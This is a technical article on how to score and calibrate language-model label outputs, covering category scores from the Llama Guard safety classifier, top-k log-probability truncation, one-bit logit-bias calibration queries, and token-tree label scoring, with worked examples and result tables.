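Dropping unlikely paths limits the computation. An answer can begin with only one path of a given length, so the probabilities of all paths of that length add up to at most 1. If the search drops every path below 0.01, no more than 100 can remain at any step. Usually far fewer will remain, because a confident model puts nearly all its probability on one or two continuations. All the paths share the same prompt, so the computer needs to process it only once. An evaluator must still be able to run the model from any partial answer, which is easy with a downloaded model such as Llama Guard but often impossible through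 a commercial interface.

### Why some categories still get zero

The totals leave out the probability of any path the search drops. The next table shows the results of repeating the search on the shopkeeper example with two cut-offs, assuming that the search drops a path before adding its probability to any total.

| Cut-off | Total for S1 | Total for S2 | Probability of dropped paths |
|---|---|---|---|
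| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |

With a cut-off of 0.20, S2 again scores zero, although its true total is 0.30, because no single path to it reaches the cut-off. The cut-off is most likely to drop categories that the model tends to mention second or third, because by then the path's probability has already been multiplied by several others. Following only the few most likely tokens at each step also gives zero to any category outside that group.

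A zero from the search is better founded than an assumed zero, because it means the model gave the category little probability along the paths the search followed. The evaluator can also bound the category's true total, which lies between the amount the search found and that amount plus the total probability of the dropped paths. With the cut-off of 0.15, the total for S2 must be between 0.18 and 0.30. If the dropped paths had a total probability of only 0.001, a zero could be wrong by no more than 0.001, which hardly matters for the Brier score but still matters for log loss and for ties.

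Zeros are most likely when the model gives "safe" a probability close to 1. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.004 and the cut-off is 0.01, the search drops the whole branch at the first step, and all 14 categories get zero. Harmful messages that the model missed in this way are tied with the harmless ones. A cut-off relative to the probability of "unsafe" would avoid this, but would make the search longer for these messages, most of which are harmless.

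### Better ranking on two datasets

Praharaj and Kasundra tested the scores on 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and chatbot answers (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Language models wrote the synthetic texts and checked their labels. For BeaverTails, crowdworkers judged each question together with its answer and marked which of 14 kinds of harm applied; they could mark more than one.

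| Llama Guard 3 | Conditional probability | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, synthetic texts | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| AUROC, BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| F1, synthetic texts | 0.701 | 0.768 |
| F1, BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.449 |

AUROC, the probability that a text with the category scores higher than a text without it (counting ties as half), rose from 0.78 to 0.91 on the synthetic texts and from 0.64 to about 0.80 on BeaverTails.

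F1 improved less than AUROC, and the dataset with the larger gain in AUROC had the smaller gain in F1. This would be expected if many of the improvements were among low scores. Raising a missed category's score from 0 to 0.04 can improve AUROC by ranking it above thousands of correctly omitted categories, even if the score is still far below the decision threshold. F1 changes only when a score crosses that threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, the marginal probability would add S2 to the shopkeeper answer, whereas an assumed score of zero would leave it out at any positive threshold.

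Results on BeaverTails may be lower partly because its categories differ from Llama Guard's. Ji and colleagues have a separate category for animal abuse, while Meta puts violence towards animals under violent crimes. Ji and colleagues also group drugs and weapons together, while Meta puts drug and weapons crimes under non-violent crimes and has another category for weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator has to match the two sets of categories or put the BeaverTails categories in the prompt, and either choice can cause a sensible answer to be counted as an error. Inan and colleagues consider fair comparison difficult for this reason whenever the test set and the model follow different policies.

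The human labels are also uncertain. In the 30,207-pair version of BeaverTails, only one crowdworker labelled each pair. In the larger version, which has several annotations per pair, crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe. Agreement on the exact category could well be lower.

### How much of the gain could come from breaking ties

If the omitted categories had a conditional score of zero, they were tied with each other, and those ties account for part of the gap between 0.777 and 0.906. The formula from the labour example shows how large that part could be. The estimate below is not from Praharaj and Kasundra. It treats all categories alike and assumes a false-positive rate $f$ of 0.02.

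If categories the model doesn't output are given a score of zero, AUROC is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r - f)$, where $r is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.777 then implies a recall of about 0.57, and an AUROC of 0.640 implies about 0.30. The share of positive-negative pairs tied at zero is $(1-r)(1-f)$.

| If omitted categories scored zero | Synthetic texts | BeaverTails |
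|---|---|---|
| Implied recall | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Comparisons tied at zero | 42% | 69% |
| AUROC with conditional probability | 0.777 | 0.640 |
| AUROC if every tie were broken correctly | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AUROC with marginal probability | 0.906 | 0.805 |
| AUROC among tied cases that would explain the whole gain | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Breaking the ties could therefore explain the entire gain on both datasets, even with only a moderately good ranking among omitted cases. Comparisons between a correctly emitted category and a correctly omitted one already get full credit, and comparisons involving a wrongly emitted category account for at most $f$, or 0.02, of the possible improvement. More than four-fifths of each gain would therefore have to come from the ties.

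The published F1 scores are compatible with a fill value of zero. With a recall of 0.57, an F1 of 0.701 implies a precision of 0.90, and the same calculation for BeaverTails gives a precision of 0.69. Neither is implausible for Llama Guard, but another fill value could also fit the scores.

The improvement is still real, since marginal probabilities rank messages by category far better than a column that is mostly zeros. But it would then be only weak evidence about whether marginal probability is a better score than conditional probability for the categories that the model does write. Computing AUROC on only those categories would test that directly, although the evaluator would have to check that enough of them were wrong to give a stable result.

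Some of the better ranking may also come from the first word of the answer. Suppose an evaluator ignored the categories and gave all 14 the probability of "unsafe", and suppose that this probability separated safe from unsafe pairs perfectly. In the smaller version of BeaverTails, 42.68% of the pairs are safe. For a rare category, the score would then win every comparison with a safe pair and half of those with other unsafe pairs:

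$$0.43 \times 1 + 0.57 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.71$$

A score with no information about the kind of harm could thus beat the 0.640 for conditional probability, and it would reach 0.77 for a category that applied to a fifth of all pairs. The marginal probability's 0.805 is higher still, so if the test set had a similar mix, the totals must contain some information about which category applies. But they contain less than the distance between 0.805 and 0.5 suggests. Using the probability of "unsafe" as a baseline would show how much the search itself adds.

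### Doubts about the first word affect every category

A category's marginal probability is the chance that the model would write that category. Praharaj and Kasundra report neither ECE nor Brier score, so their results do not show whether a category with a marginal probability of 0.30 has a 30% chance of applying.

There is good reason to doubt that the two chances match for Llama Guard. Every answer that names a category starts with "unsafe", so no category's total can exceed the probability of that word. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured the calibration of the safe-or-unsafe verdict on BeaverTails. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.256 and was right about 72% of the time. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 98%.

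When such a model wrongly calls a message safe, it will often leave only one or two percentage points for all the categories that apply. Temperature scaling helped somewhat. It divides a score's logit by a constant $T$, which moves the score towards 0.5 if $T$ is above 1. With $T = 5$, the highest value Pinneri and Louizos allowed, the ECE fell to 0.174 and accuracy did not change.

The same correction could be applied to category scores by correcting only the first step. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.02 and answers that include S2 account for half of it, so the marginal probability of S2 is 0.01. Temperature scaling with $T = 5$ raises 0.02 to 0.31, and the corrected score for S2 becomes 0.16. A moderator who reviews messages scoring above 0.1 would now see this one. Whether 0.16 is more accurate than 0.01 depends on the later steps, which this correction does not change.

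Small changes in wording can also change the cap. Pinneri and Louizos give an example in which a guard model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe and a differently worded refusal as 0.41 safe. In a search over answers, that would raise the cap on every category's total from 0.02 to 0.59, although neither reply is harmful. When they tested Llama Guard 3 8B, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for half of the replies that the model had first scored as confidently unsafe, but for only 0.25% of those it had scored as confidently safe.

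Better ranking is weak evidence of better calibration, even between models built for the same job. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guard models on safe-or-unsafe decisions. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But it had a much higher ECE than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, which had the lowest average ECE at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard also made wrong decisions with over 90% confidence more often than LLaDA-Guard did.

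A single ECE would not be enough to judge Llama Guard's category scores either. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that Llama-3.1-8B, which flags too much, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE, 0.127, but also the highest miss rate among the models the benchmark ranks. Llama Guard has 14 categories, and most of them are absent from most messages, so a pooled ECE could hide even larger differences.

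### Asking about one category at a time

Inan and colleagues had already used a simpler way to score each category. They put only that category in the prompt and used the probability that the first token was "unsafe" as its score. The model doesn't need to generate a list of categories, so the score doesn't depend on their order or on where the list ends, and no category gets zero because a search dropped it.

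For Llama Guard 3, this takes 14 runs per message. Each run produces only one token, but the prompt places the categories before the conversation, so the model must process the conversation again each time. A search with few surviving paths could well take less compute, especially for long conversations.

Llama Guard's training partly prepared it for such prompts. In some training prompts, Inan and colleagues removed random categories that the message did not violate. In others, they removed all the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories listed in the prompt.

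The training data may nevertheless have made the scores too low for a message's less obvious categories. Inan and colleagues' counts for the six categories and "safe" add up to 13,997, the number of annotated prompts, so each prompt had one label. Their rules also reserve one category, criminal planning, for messages that no other category covers. If annotators filed a message about both violence and illegal weapons under violence, then when the training procedure removed the violence category from the prompt and left the weapons category in, it taught the model to answer "safe". A prompt that lists only the weapons category recreates that situation.

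The same data would teach a model to write one category and stop, which would lower the marginal probability of a second category as well. If two categories clearly applied and the model always chose one of them at random, neither total could average more than 0.50. Llama Guard 3 may have kept some of this tendency, since its training reused the English data from Llama Guard and added more, according to Meta's model description, *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

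Comparisons between single-category scores also depend on which messages count as negatives. Inan and colleagues counted every message outside the category as a negative when they tested Llama Guard. For competing tools on unfamiliar policies, they used only harmless messages as negatives, leaving out those that violated other categories. They warn that this can make results look too good, because it removes the hardest negatives. A threat of violence is easier to tell from a recipe than from a hateful insult, so a score could have a high per-category AUROC against harmless messages while hardly distinguishing one kind of harm from another.

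## Yes-or-no labels through an interface that returns only the likeliest tokens

Asking about one label at a time gives every label a score but takes a separate run for each. Naming all the labels in one prompt and having the model write a yes or a no for each takes only one run. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to find moral values in text. Its main prompt lists five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and asks for a 1 or a 0 after each name in a fixed template.

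Every label now has its own step, where the model chooses between 1 and 0, so labels no longer compete for probability and the model cannot end the list early. Each digit still depends on the digits before it, but that dependence seems to help. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about the authority foundation alone, its F1 on Reddit comments was 0.17, and adding its answers for the other four foundations to the prompt raised F1 to about 0.47. Changing the order of the foundations in the all-in-one prompt changed AUROC on tweets by only about 0.01.

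### Looking for the other digit

OpenAI's interface gave Chen and colleagues the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. If both digits were on the list, they rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the other digit was missing, they gave the written digit a probability of 1. The score for the label is therefore

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1}{p_0+p_1} & \text{if both digits are listed} \\[1ex] 1 & \text{if only 1 is listed} \\ 0 & \text{if only 0 is listed} \end{cases}$$

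where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the two digits. The table applies the rule to log-probabilities from an example in *MoVa*.

| Foundation | Written digit | Other digit | Score for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 1, with 0.698 | 0, with 0.301 | 0.698 / 0.999 = 0.70 |
| Authority | 0, with 0.670 | 1, with 0.223 | 0.223 / 0.893 = 0.25 |
| Fairness | 0, with 0.990 | 1, not listed | 0 |

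(The text of the example gives fairness a final score of 1.0. That is probably a slip, because it contradicts the paper's own formula and would turn the model's surest "no" into a certain "yes".)

The zero for fairness has a better basis than an assumed zero for a label missing from a list. The model did answer the question about fairness, and the 20 tokens show that it was very unlikely to write 1. But an exact zero still makes log loss infinite if the label applies, and the evaluator can avoid it. An unlisted token cannot be more likely than the least likely token on the list. If that token has a log-probability of −11, or a probability of 0.000017, then

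$$s \le \frac{0.000017}{0.990 + 0.000017} = 0.000017$$

Using this upper bound gives a log loss of 11.0 if fairness does apply. The model's true loss would be at least that large, but this figure comes from the model's output rather than a software library's default. For AUROC, leaving such cases tied is safer, since differences between their bounds depend mostly on the other tokens on the list.

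An evaluator who saved only the probability of the written digit can still calculate a looser bound on the missing digit's probability. The missing digit and the other 19 listed tokens have a total probability of at most 0.01, and the missing digit is the least likely of these 20, so its probability is at most 0.01/20 = 0.0005.

Rescaling can also hide a failed prompt. If the model gave 0.02 to "0", 0.01 to "1" and most of the rest to the word "unclear", the rule would return 0.33, the same score as if the model had given 0.67 to "0" and 0.33 to "1". Recording $p_0 + p_1$, which is only 0.03 here, would reveal the problem.

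Leaving out the less likely tokens probably has little effect on ranking. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) had three open models give yes-or-no verdicts on solutions to maths problems, and compared scores from the full vocabulary with scores from the top 20 or 40 tokens. AUROC changed by at most 0.00009. In at most 7 of 4,883 cases, neither verdict was among the top tokens, and these cases received a neutral score of 0.5. Ties were common even with the full vocabulary. One set of 1,319 verdicts had only 144 distinct scores, and 96% of the scores were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.

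### A formal test on four-choice questions

Truncating the list could still affect calibration. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on questions with four options. It defines the model's confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total for all four letters. According to the audit, the effect of truncation is at most the probability of the letters missing from the list.

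The bound follows from a short calculation. Let $S$ be the total probability of the four letters, $\mu$ the part that belongs to unlisted letters and $p$ the probability of the chosen one. Truncation raises the confidence from $c = p/S$ to $c' = p/(S-\mu)$, and the difference is

$$c' - c = c'\,\frac{\mu}{S} \le \frac{\mu}{S}$$

If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.001, and D is not on the list, the confidence in A rises from 0.9082 to 0.9091. This increase of 0.0009 is within the bound of 0.0010.

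The audit then tested whether the two ways of measuring ECE are equivalent. An ordinary significance test cannot show this because, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a non-significant result often means only that the sample was too small to detect a difference. The audit instead used two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.02, chosen in advance. One test has to rule out a difference of −0.02 or lower, and the other a difference of +0.02 or higher. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions and compared the two versions of ECE on each resample.

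The versions were equivalent in all four conditions, each of which used a model the researchers ran themselves. The largest difference in ECE was 0.00006, less than 1/300 of the margin. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) appears to describe the same experiments. In that paper, shortening lists of about 99,000 tokens did not change calibration error as long as at least five tokens remained.

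The same kind of test was inconclusive for three other comparisons, which used 198 graduate-level science questions and a margin of 0.015 in Brier score. That can easily happen with so few questions. If the difference in squared error had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the 90% confidence interval would extend 0.0175 on either side of the estimate, beyond the margin even if the estimate were zero.

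The method of combining token probabilities in answers of several tokens had a much larger effect. Sneiderman compared five methods: the product, two kinds of average, the lowest value and the first token alone. The choice changed a model's ECE by 0.15 to 0.29. Evaluators whose labels have several tokens should therefore consider this choice before the length of the list.

### Why long label sets are harder

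A list of 20 tokens has room for four letters but not for 103 news topics. Even if every token began a different topic, at least 83 topics would be missing at each step. Some entries would also be spelling variants, such as the same word with and without a capital letter.

The audit also measured confidence only in the letter the model chose, which is normally on the list of returned tokens. Truncation also barely changes the corresponding measure in a multi-label task, the ECE on emitted labels. Truncation can distort the scores of omitted labels, but the audit's ECE does not include those.

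Truncation can change the ranking of those labels a great deal. In the first labour example, the model missed 20 labour articles and correctly left the label out of 940 others. Suppose that "labour" appears among the 20 likeliest tokens for 12 of the missed articles and 40 of the others. If each of these articles gets the same small positive score and the rest get zero, the AUROC among omitted cases is

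$$\frac{12}{20}\cdot\frac{900}{940} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{12}{20}\cdot\frac{40}{940} + \frac{8}{20}\cdot\frac{900}{940}\right) = 0.78$$

A truncated list raises the overall AUROC from 0.795 with assumed zeros to 0.905, so it is well worth using. The full distribution could raise it further by separating the eight remaining misses from the 900 correct omissions they are tied with.

Labels of several tokens cause another problem, because the interface lists alternatives for each token, not for the whole label. If "agri" is listed as an alternative to "trade", the interface does not return the probability that "culture" would follow to complete "agriculture", because the model output "trade" instead.

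Truncation loses more probability in ordinary text, where many continuations are possible. Sneiderman found that at about one position in five, the 20 most likely tokens left out more than 1% of the probability. A long label set probably falls between ordinary text and four letters. Asking for a digit per label, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids all these problems, but the answer gets longer with each label. This is practical for five moral foundations, but 8,930 medical codes would require a very long answer.

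### Measuring calibration when the interface returns no probabilities

An interface that hides probabilities may still let the user change them through logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the software selects a token. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use this setting to estimate calibration from the written answers alone.

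The model answers a true-or-false question with A or B. If $z_+$ is the logit of the letter that means "true" and $z_-$ that of the other letter, the hidden probability of "true" is $S = \sigma(z_+ - z_-)$. To find out whether $S$ is at least $t$, the evaluator adds

$$b_t = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the logit for "true" and requests the most likely token. For a threshold of 0.8, the bias is −1.39. If the model's probability of "true" is 0.75, the logits differ by 1.10, the bias reverses their order and the model writes "false". If the probability is 0.90, the difference is 2.20 and the answer stays "true". Each answer reveals one bit of information, namely whether the score reaches the threshold. Adding 50 to both letters keeps the model from writing anything else.

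Repeating the query with different thresholds would locate each score precisely, but Plaud and colleagues use at most one query per case. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins and the cases into $M$ groups, and test each group at the lower edge of one bin. For the group $G_k$ tested at the edge $t_k$, they compute the average

$$D_k(a) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in G_k} r_i\,(y_i - a)$$

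where $n_k$ is the size of the group, $a$ is the midpoint of a bin, and $r_i$ is 1 if case $i$ reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A bin from $t_{m-1}$ to $t_m$, with midpoint $a_m$, contributes the difference between the averages at its two edges:

$$\hat\Delta_m = D_{m-1}(a_m) - D_m(a_m)$$ The estimated calibration error is the sum of $\lvert\hat\Delta_m\rvert$ over all bins.

For example, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might be estimated from two groups of 1,000 cases. In the group tested at 0.8, 300 cases reach the threshold and the label applies to 240 of them, so the first term is (240 − 0.85 × 300)/1000 = −0.015. In the group tested at 0.9, 200 reach it and the label applies to 170, so the second term is (170 − 0.85 × 200)/1000 = 0. The difference of −0.015 means the model is overconfident in this bin. The counts imply that about 100 cases in 1,000 have scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and that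 the label applies to about 70 of them. That rate is 0.15 below 0.85, and multiplying this gap by the bin's weight of 0.1 gives the same 0.015.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and 56,168 true-or-false statements made from MMLU's four-choice questions. Because the models were open, the researchers could compare each estimate with the ECE computed from the actual probabilities. The last four columns of the table give the root mean squared error of each estimate.

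| Model and dataset | ECE from probabilities | One-bit method | Stated confidence | One sampled answer | Search with four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.035 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | under 0.001 |
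| Gemma 2, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.001 |

The one-bit method was the most accurate of the three single-query methods in six of the eight cases. The errors for stated confidence show only that its ECE differed from that of the token probabilities, not that it was badly calibrated. Locating each score by repeated queries took about four or five queries per case to reach accuracy similar to the one-bit method's.

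For these large tests, Plaud and colleagues calculated the one-bit answers from the known probabilities instead of running the biased queries. As a check, they ran 4,000 of the queries, and every answer matched the calculated one. The tests did not include a commercial interface.

### Rare labels and the one-bit method

The method extends to multi-label tasks, with one true-or-false question per text-label pair. But its calibration estimate replaces every score in a bin with the bin's midpoint, which works badly for rare labels. The paper's theory suggests that the number of bins should grow with the fifth root of the number of cases, which means about four bins for 1,000 articles. In the labour example with invented scores, 940 articles scored 0.01 and the label applied to none of them. These articles should add 0.009 to the ECE. With four bins, each score is replaced by 0.125 and the articles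 add 0.118, almost four times the correct ECE for the whole label. A very narrow first bin would largely fix this. The same effect may explain the relatively large errors for Qwen, whose scores are mostly near 0 and 1.

The Brier score needs no bins. The evaluator draws a random threshold $T$ between 0 and 1 for each case, observes $B$, which is 1 if the score reaches $T$ and 0 otherwise, and records

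$$2\,\bigl[\,y(1-T)(1-B) + (1-y)\,T B\,\bigr]$$

The average of this quantity over all thresholds is exactly the squared error. For a score of 0.8 on a label that applies, only thresholds above 0.8 contribute, and the average is 0.04. The random thresholds add a little noise. With the invented labour scores, they would add a standard error of about 0.003 to a Brier score of 0.019 on 1,000 articles. On the real models, the error was always below 0.007.

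Log loss is harder to estimate because a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 reduced the estimation error for Qwen on BoolQ from about 1.15 to 0.26, which is still large.

None of these estimates gives a score for an individual text. A newsroom could use them to learn whether a model is overconfident, but not to choose which articles an editor should check. They can still supply a single correction for all answers. Plaud and colleagues fitted a temperature with one query per case and achieved, on average, over 98% of the improvement in log loss that they got with the actual probabilities.

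### The letters themselves affect the score

A model may be biased toward the label A over B, whatever the letters mean. Plaud and colleagues measured this bias by swapping the letters' meanings and comparing the probability of the same answer before and after the swap.

| Model | Average change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5.6 |
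| Gemma 2 | 4.0 |

For Mistral and Llama, the choice of letters can matter more than the calibration error the evaluator wants to measure, which was only 0.060 (ECE) for Llama on MMLU. Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random for each question, so a bias toward A does not consistently favour "true" or "false" across the dataset. It still distorts individual scores, and correcting them would require a second query with the letters swapped. Digits such as *MoVa*'s 1 and 0 could introduce a similar bias, which an evaluator could check for by reversing their meanings on a sample.

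### What OpenAI's interface offers in late 2026

*Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's two main text interfaces, covers models up to the GPT-6 series. The interface can return the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, though it sometimes returns fewer than requested. It accepts logit biases from −100 to 100, which is enough for the one-bit method. The largest bias that method used in the tests was about 11.5 on top of the common 50. The newer Responses interface also returns log-probabilities if the developer requests them.

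The reference warns that support for these settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can switch reasoning off in some models. OpenAI lists "none" as a reasoning level for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Terra. The lowest level is "low" for GPT-6.1 Sol and for the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as the company's most capable.

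Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that reasoning often blocks access to log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Others got log-probabilities from models ranging from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but some requests for two or more alternatives failed. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that one chat model, which OpenAI has since deprecated, accepted logit bias but did not return log-probabilities. The one-bit method is designed for this situation. These are individual reports about older models, so it is better to test a current model than to infer its behavior from them.

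The reference mentions no conflict between log-probabilities and structured output, which forces an answer into a given format such as *MoVa*'s template. An evaluator should still test the exact combination of model, reasoning level and format before a large run, and check the log-probabilities it returns. When Chen and colleagues requested log-probabilities from DeepSeek's interface, it returned −9999 for every candidate token. Those values all convert to probabilities of zero, and every label gets a score of exactly 0 or 1.

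*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that the log-probabilities from such interfaces are usually non-deterministic, so even the values they return can change between identical requests. A digit near the bottom of the list could therefore appear in one run and be missing in the next. The effect on ranking seems small, since Chen and colleagues ran their prompt five times and got almost the same AUROC each time.

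When a model reasons before answering, any score the interface returns is the probability of the final digit given the reasoning the model has just written. If the reasoning ends with "so fairness does not apply", the digit 0 will be nearly certain, however close the decision was beforehand. The one-bit method has another problem, because a bias of 50 on the letters A and B would fill the reasoning with those letters if the interface applied the bias there too.

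## Intent and topic labels: scoring every label instead of only the one written

Researchers who run a model themselves can score every permitted label in full instead of depending on a short list of likely tokens. Cook and Song compared this full-label scoring with stated and sampled confidence on five tasks in which exactly one label is right.

| Dataset | Task | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Does the evidence support a claim? | 3 |
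| SST-5 | Sentiment of film reviews | 5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic of forum posts | 20 |
| Banking77 | What a bank customer wants | 77 |
| CLINC150 | What the user of a virtual assistant wants | 151 |

The experiments used eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and Qwen families. The prompts contained no labelled examples, and the models answered without reasoning first.

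### A tree of label tokens

Some labels start with the same token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do in SST-5. Cook and Song arrange the tokens in a tree, where labels share a branch until they diverge. For SST-5, the first step has four branches, one each for "very", "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the "very" branch then splits in two. The software records the model's probability for every permitted token and processes shared parts such as "very" only once. It also records the probability that the answer ends after the label, which the invented example below sets to 1.

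Suppose for one review the model gives "very" 0.50, "positive" 0.30, "neutral" 0.06 and "negative" 0.04. The other 0.10 goes to tokens that start no label, such as "Answer". After "very", it gives "positive" 0.90 and "negative" 0.05, and the other 0.05 goes elsewhere. The model would write "very positive", but the probabilities in the tree are enough to score all five labels.

Total likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens and then rescales the results over all labels:

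$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}), \qquad \hat p(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $n$ is the number of tokens in label $y$. For "very positive", $e^{s(y)}$ is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The values for all five labels sum to 0.875, so the score for "very positive" is 0.45/0.875 = 0.51.

Every extra token lowers a sum of log-probabilities, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. Length normalisation therefore divides $s(y)$ by $n$. A milder version, which Google introduced for machine translation, divides it by $((5+n)/6)^{0.6}$. The probability tree rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens at each branching point so that they add up to 1, then multiplies them along each path, without adjusting for length.

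| Label | Total likelihood | Length-normalised | Google's version | Probability tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Positive | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Very negative | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Total likelihood and the probability tree differ only in how they treat the 0.05 probability assigned after "very" to tokens that don't continue a label. Length normalisation has a much larger effect, more than quadrupling the score of "very negative" and moving it above "neutral" and "negative" only because its name has two tokens.

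### Skipping tokens that involve no choice

Many tokens in a label are forced. If only one Banking77 label starts with "activate", the rest of "activate_my_card" follows automatically. Cook and Song propose decision-only scoring, which uses the same formulas but counts only tokens that had at least one permitted alternative. With the Gemma 4 tokenizer, this removes 96% of the decoding steps on Banking77, 92% on CLINC150 and 88% on 20 Newsgroups. Running time falls by less because of overheads.

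Leaving out the forced tokens barely changed the average results for total likelihood. It matters more for length normalisation, because forced tokens can distort the score. Suppose the first tokens of the three FEVER labels have probabilities of 0.55 for "SUPPORTS", 0.40 for "NOT ENOUGH INFO" and 0.05 for "REFUTES". If "ENOUGH" and "INFO" are then certain and the other two labels have one token each, length normalisation replaces 0.40 with its cube root, 0.74. When the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, "NOT ENOUGH INFO" gets 0.55 and "SUPPORTS" gets 0.41, so two tokens that carry no information have reversed the answer. Decision-only scoring divides the log probability of "NOT ENOUGH INFO" by 1 instead of 3, which keeps "SUPPORTS" first.

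This distortion may explain why ordinary length normalisation did so poorly in the tests when Gemma 4 E4B had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The model's average accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary normalisation and 71.3% with the decision-only version.

Length normalisation can also ruin calibration without changing the answer. Suppose there are 77 labels of five tokens each, and the best label has a total probability of 0.90 while each of the others has one in a million. Normalising by length takes the fifth root of each probability, which turns 0.90 into 0.98 and one in a million into 0.063. The scores of the 76 other labels now add up to 4.8, so when all the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, confidence in the best label falls from almost 1 to 0.17.

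This flattening helps an overconfident model but can make a better-calibrated one badly underconfident. For Qwen 3 14B, length normalisation lowered the average ECE from 0.242 to 0.118. For Qwen 3.5 9B, it raised the ECE from 0.138 to 0.328. The decision-only version lowered that model's ECE from 0.138 to 0.053, the best result of any model and method in the study.

### Ranking answers and calibrating them

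The next table gives averages over nine models and five datasets. Cook and Song left out the two Llama 3.2 models. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, and ECE and Brier score use only the confidence in the chosen label.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sampled answers | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
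| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated on a five-point scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Second question: is this answer true? | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Total likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Length-normalised | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 | 0.227 |
| Length-normalised, decision-only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
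| Probability tree | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| A single letter for each label | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Label scoring separated right from wrong answers much better than stated and sampled confidence, which need only the text of the answer. Across all variants, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the other two. An editor with time to check only a tenth of the answers would find more mistakes by starting with those that have the lowest label scores.

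Sampling did worst partly because of its settings. Cook and Song drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between two tokens. If one label had a probability of 0.90 and the only alternative had 0.10, the first would appear in 98.8% of samples, and all ten samples would give that label about 88% of the time. Many answers would therefore be tied at a confidence of 1.

The five-point scale, which runs from "not at all confident" (counted as 20%) to "completely confident" (counted as 100%), had the best average calibration. Cook and Song attribute its lower AUROC to its coarseness. But stated percentages reached an AUROC of only 0.658, so a finer scale would close only a small part of the gap to label scoring.

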